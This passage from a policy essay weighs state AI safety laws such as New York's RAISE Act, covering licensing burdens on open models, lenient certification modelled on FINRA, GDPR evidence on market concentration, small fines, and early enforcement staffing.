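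A license would also burden developers of open models more than developers of closed ones. Under Anthropic's framework, a regulator could in extreme cases restrict access to a model already in use. The maker of a closed model can comply by switching it off, but nobody can recall published weights, as the signers of Microsoft's letter acknowledged. A regulator would therefore have to demand more proof of safety before an open release, though this extra burden may be justified.

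Certification can also be too lenient toward large companies. Hassabis's model is FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under federal oversight. Kahn reports that a former FINRA enforcement chief considered its fines too low, and that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. FINRA labeled no firms as high-risk in the first year after it gained the power to do so, although a consulting firm that advises securities litigators counted at least 13 that deserved the label. Anthropic anticipates a similar problem, in which developers hire whichever evaluator asks the least of them. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases.

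### Evidence on rules and concentration

The best measurements of how a technology law affects competition come from studies of privacy law. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation in *Privacy and Market Concentration*. Websites use outside vendors for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services, and the regulation made it riskier for websites to share visitors' data with these vendors. The researchers recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after enforcement began in May 2018.

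A week after enforcement began, the websites were using 15 percent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so concentration rose by 17 percent. Concentration here is the sum of the squares of the vendors' market shares. In a market with three vendors, it would rise by about 17 percent if their shares went from 50, 30 and 20 percent to 60, 24 and 16 percent. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained the most.

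By the end of 2018, overall vendor use and concentration were back near their old levels, although the effect lasted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely. Website owners may have expected strict enforcement and become less careful when it did not come.

The regulation applied to vendors of every size, while the AI laws exempt small developers, so we can't use the study to estimate how large an effect to expect. It is more useful for understanding how the effect could arise. The websites chose which vendors to drop, and cautious customers tend to stay with familiar names. Hospitals and banks might do the same with AI models if their own liability depended on choosing a safe one. A certificate could strengthen that habit if only the leading developers had one, or weaken it if an unknown company could earn one and prove that its model was just as safe.

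The AI market was already concentrated before any of the state laws took effect. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated at the end of 2025 that Anthropic had 40 percent of business spending on language models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Two years earlier, by the same estimates, OpenAI had 50 percent and Anthropic 12 percent, so the ranking can change quickly even when three companies have almost nine-tenths of the market. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and that July the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that almost equaled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. So far there is no sign that the rules have kept competitors out, though one strong entrant from abroad doesn't prove that they are harmless.

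### What a law adds to a promise

The state laws' most useful addition is a requirement that large developers follow the frameworks they publish. A developer can be fined for breaking a promise in its framework or for lying about having kept it. From 2028, Illinois's auditors will check whether developers comply. The laws also apply to companies that never made a voluntary commitment, including foreign companies that offer their models in the state.

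But each company still writes its own framework. New York requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and justify it, but does not prevent the change. Anthropic could have dropped its pause commitment in the same way under this law. A rival with a weak framework can also comply while doing much less than its competitors, so the laws do little to relieve the pressure on a careful developer to keep up.

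They may even encourage vagueness, because a precise promise is easier to break. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights gives the example of a company that says it "may" ask outside experts for input, a statement no auditor could find it had violated. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft federal bill that would address this by having licensed auditors judge whether a company's precautions are adequate and recommend better ones if they aren't. The company would not have to follow the recommendations.

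The fines are small. A leading developer that could earn $5 million a day from a new model would recover New York's maximum first fine in under five hours, so the fine alone would not persuade it to delay the release by even one day to add a safeguard. Bad publicity or a court order might, but neither New York's law nor Illinois's sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release. New York's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the law would not have helped Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon.

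New York is still hiring staff to enforce its AI law, the RAISE Act. The office that will run it made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November, the state's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Large developers have until January 1, 2027, to register.
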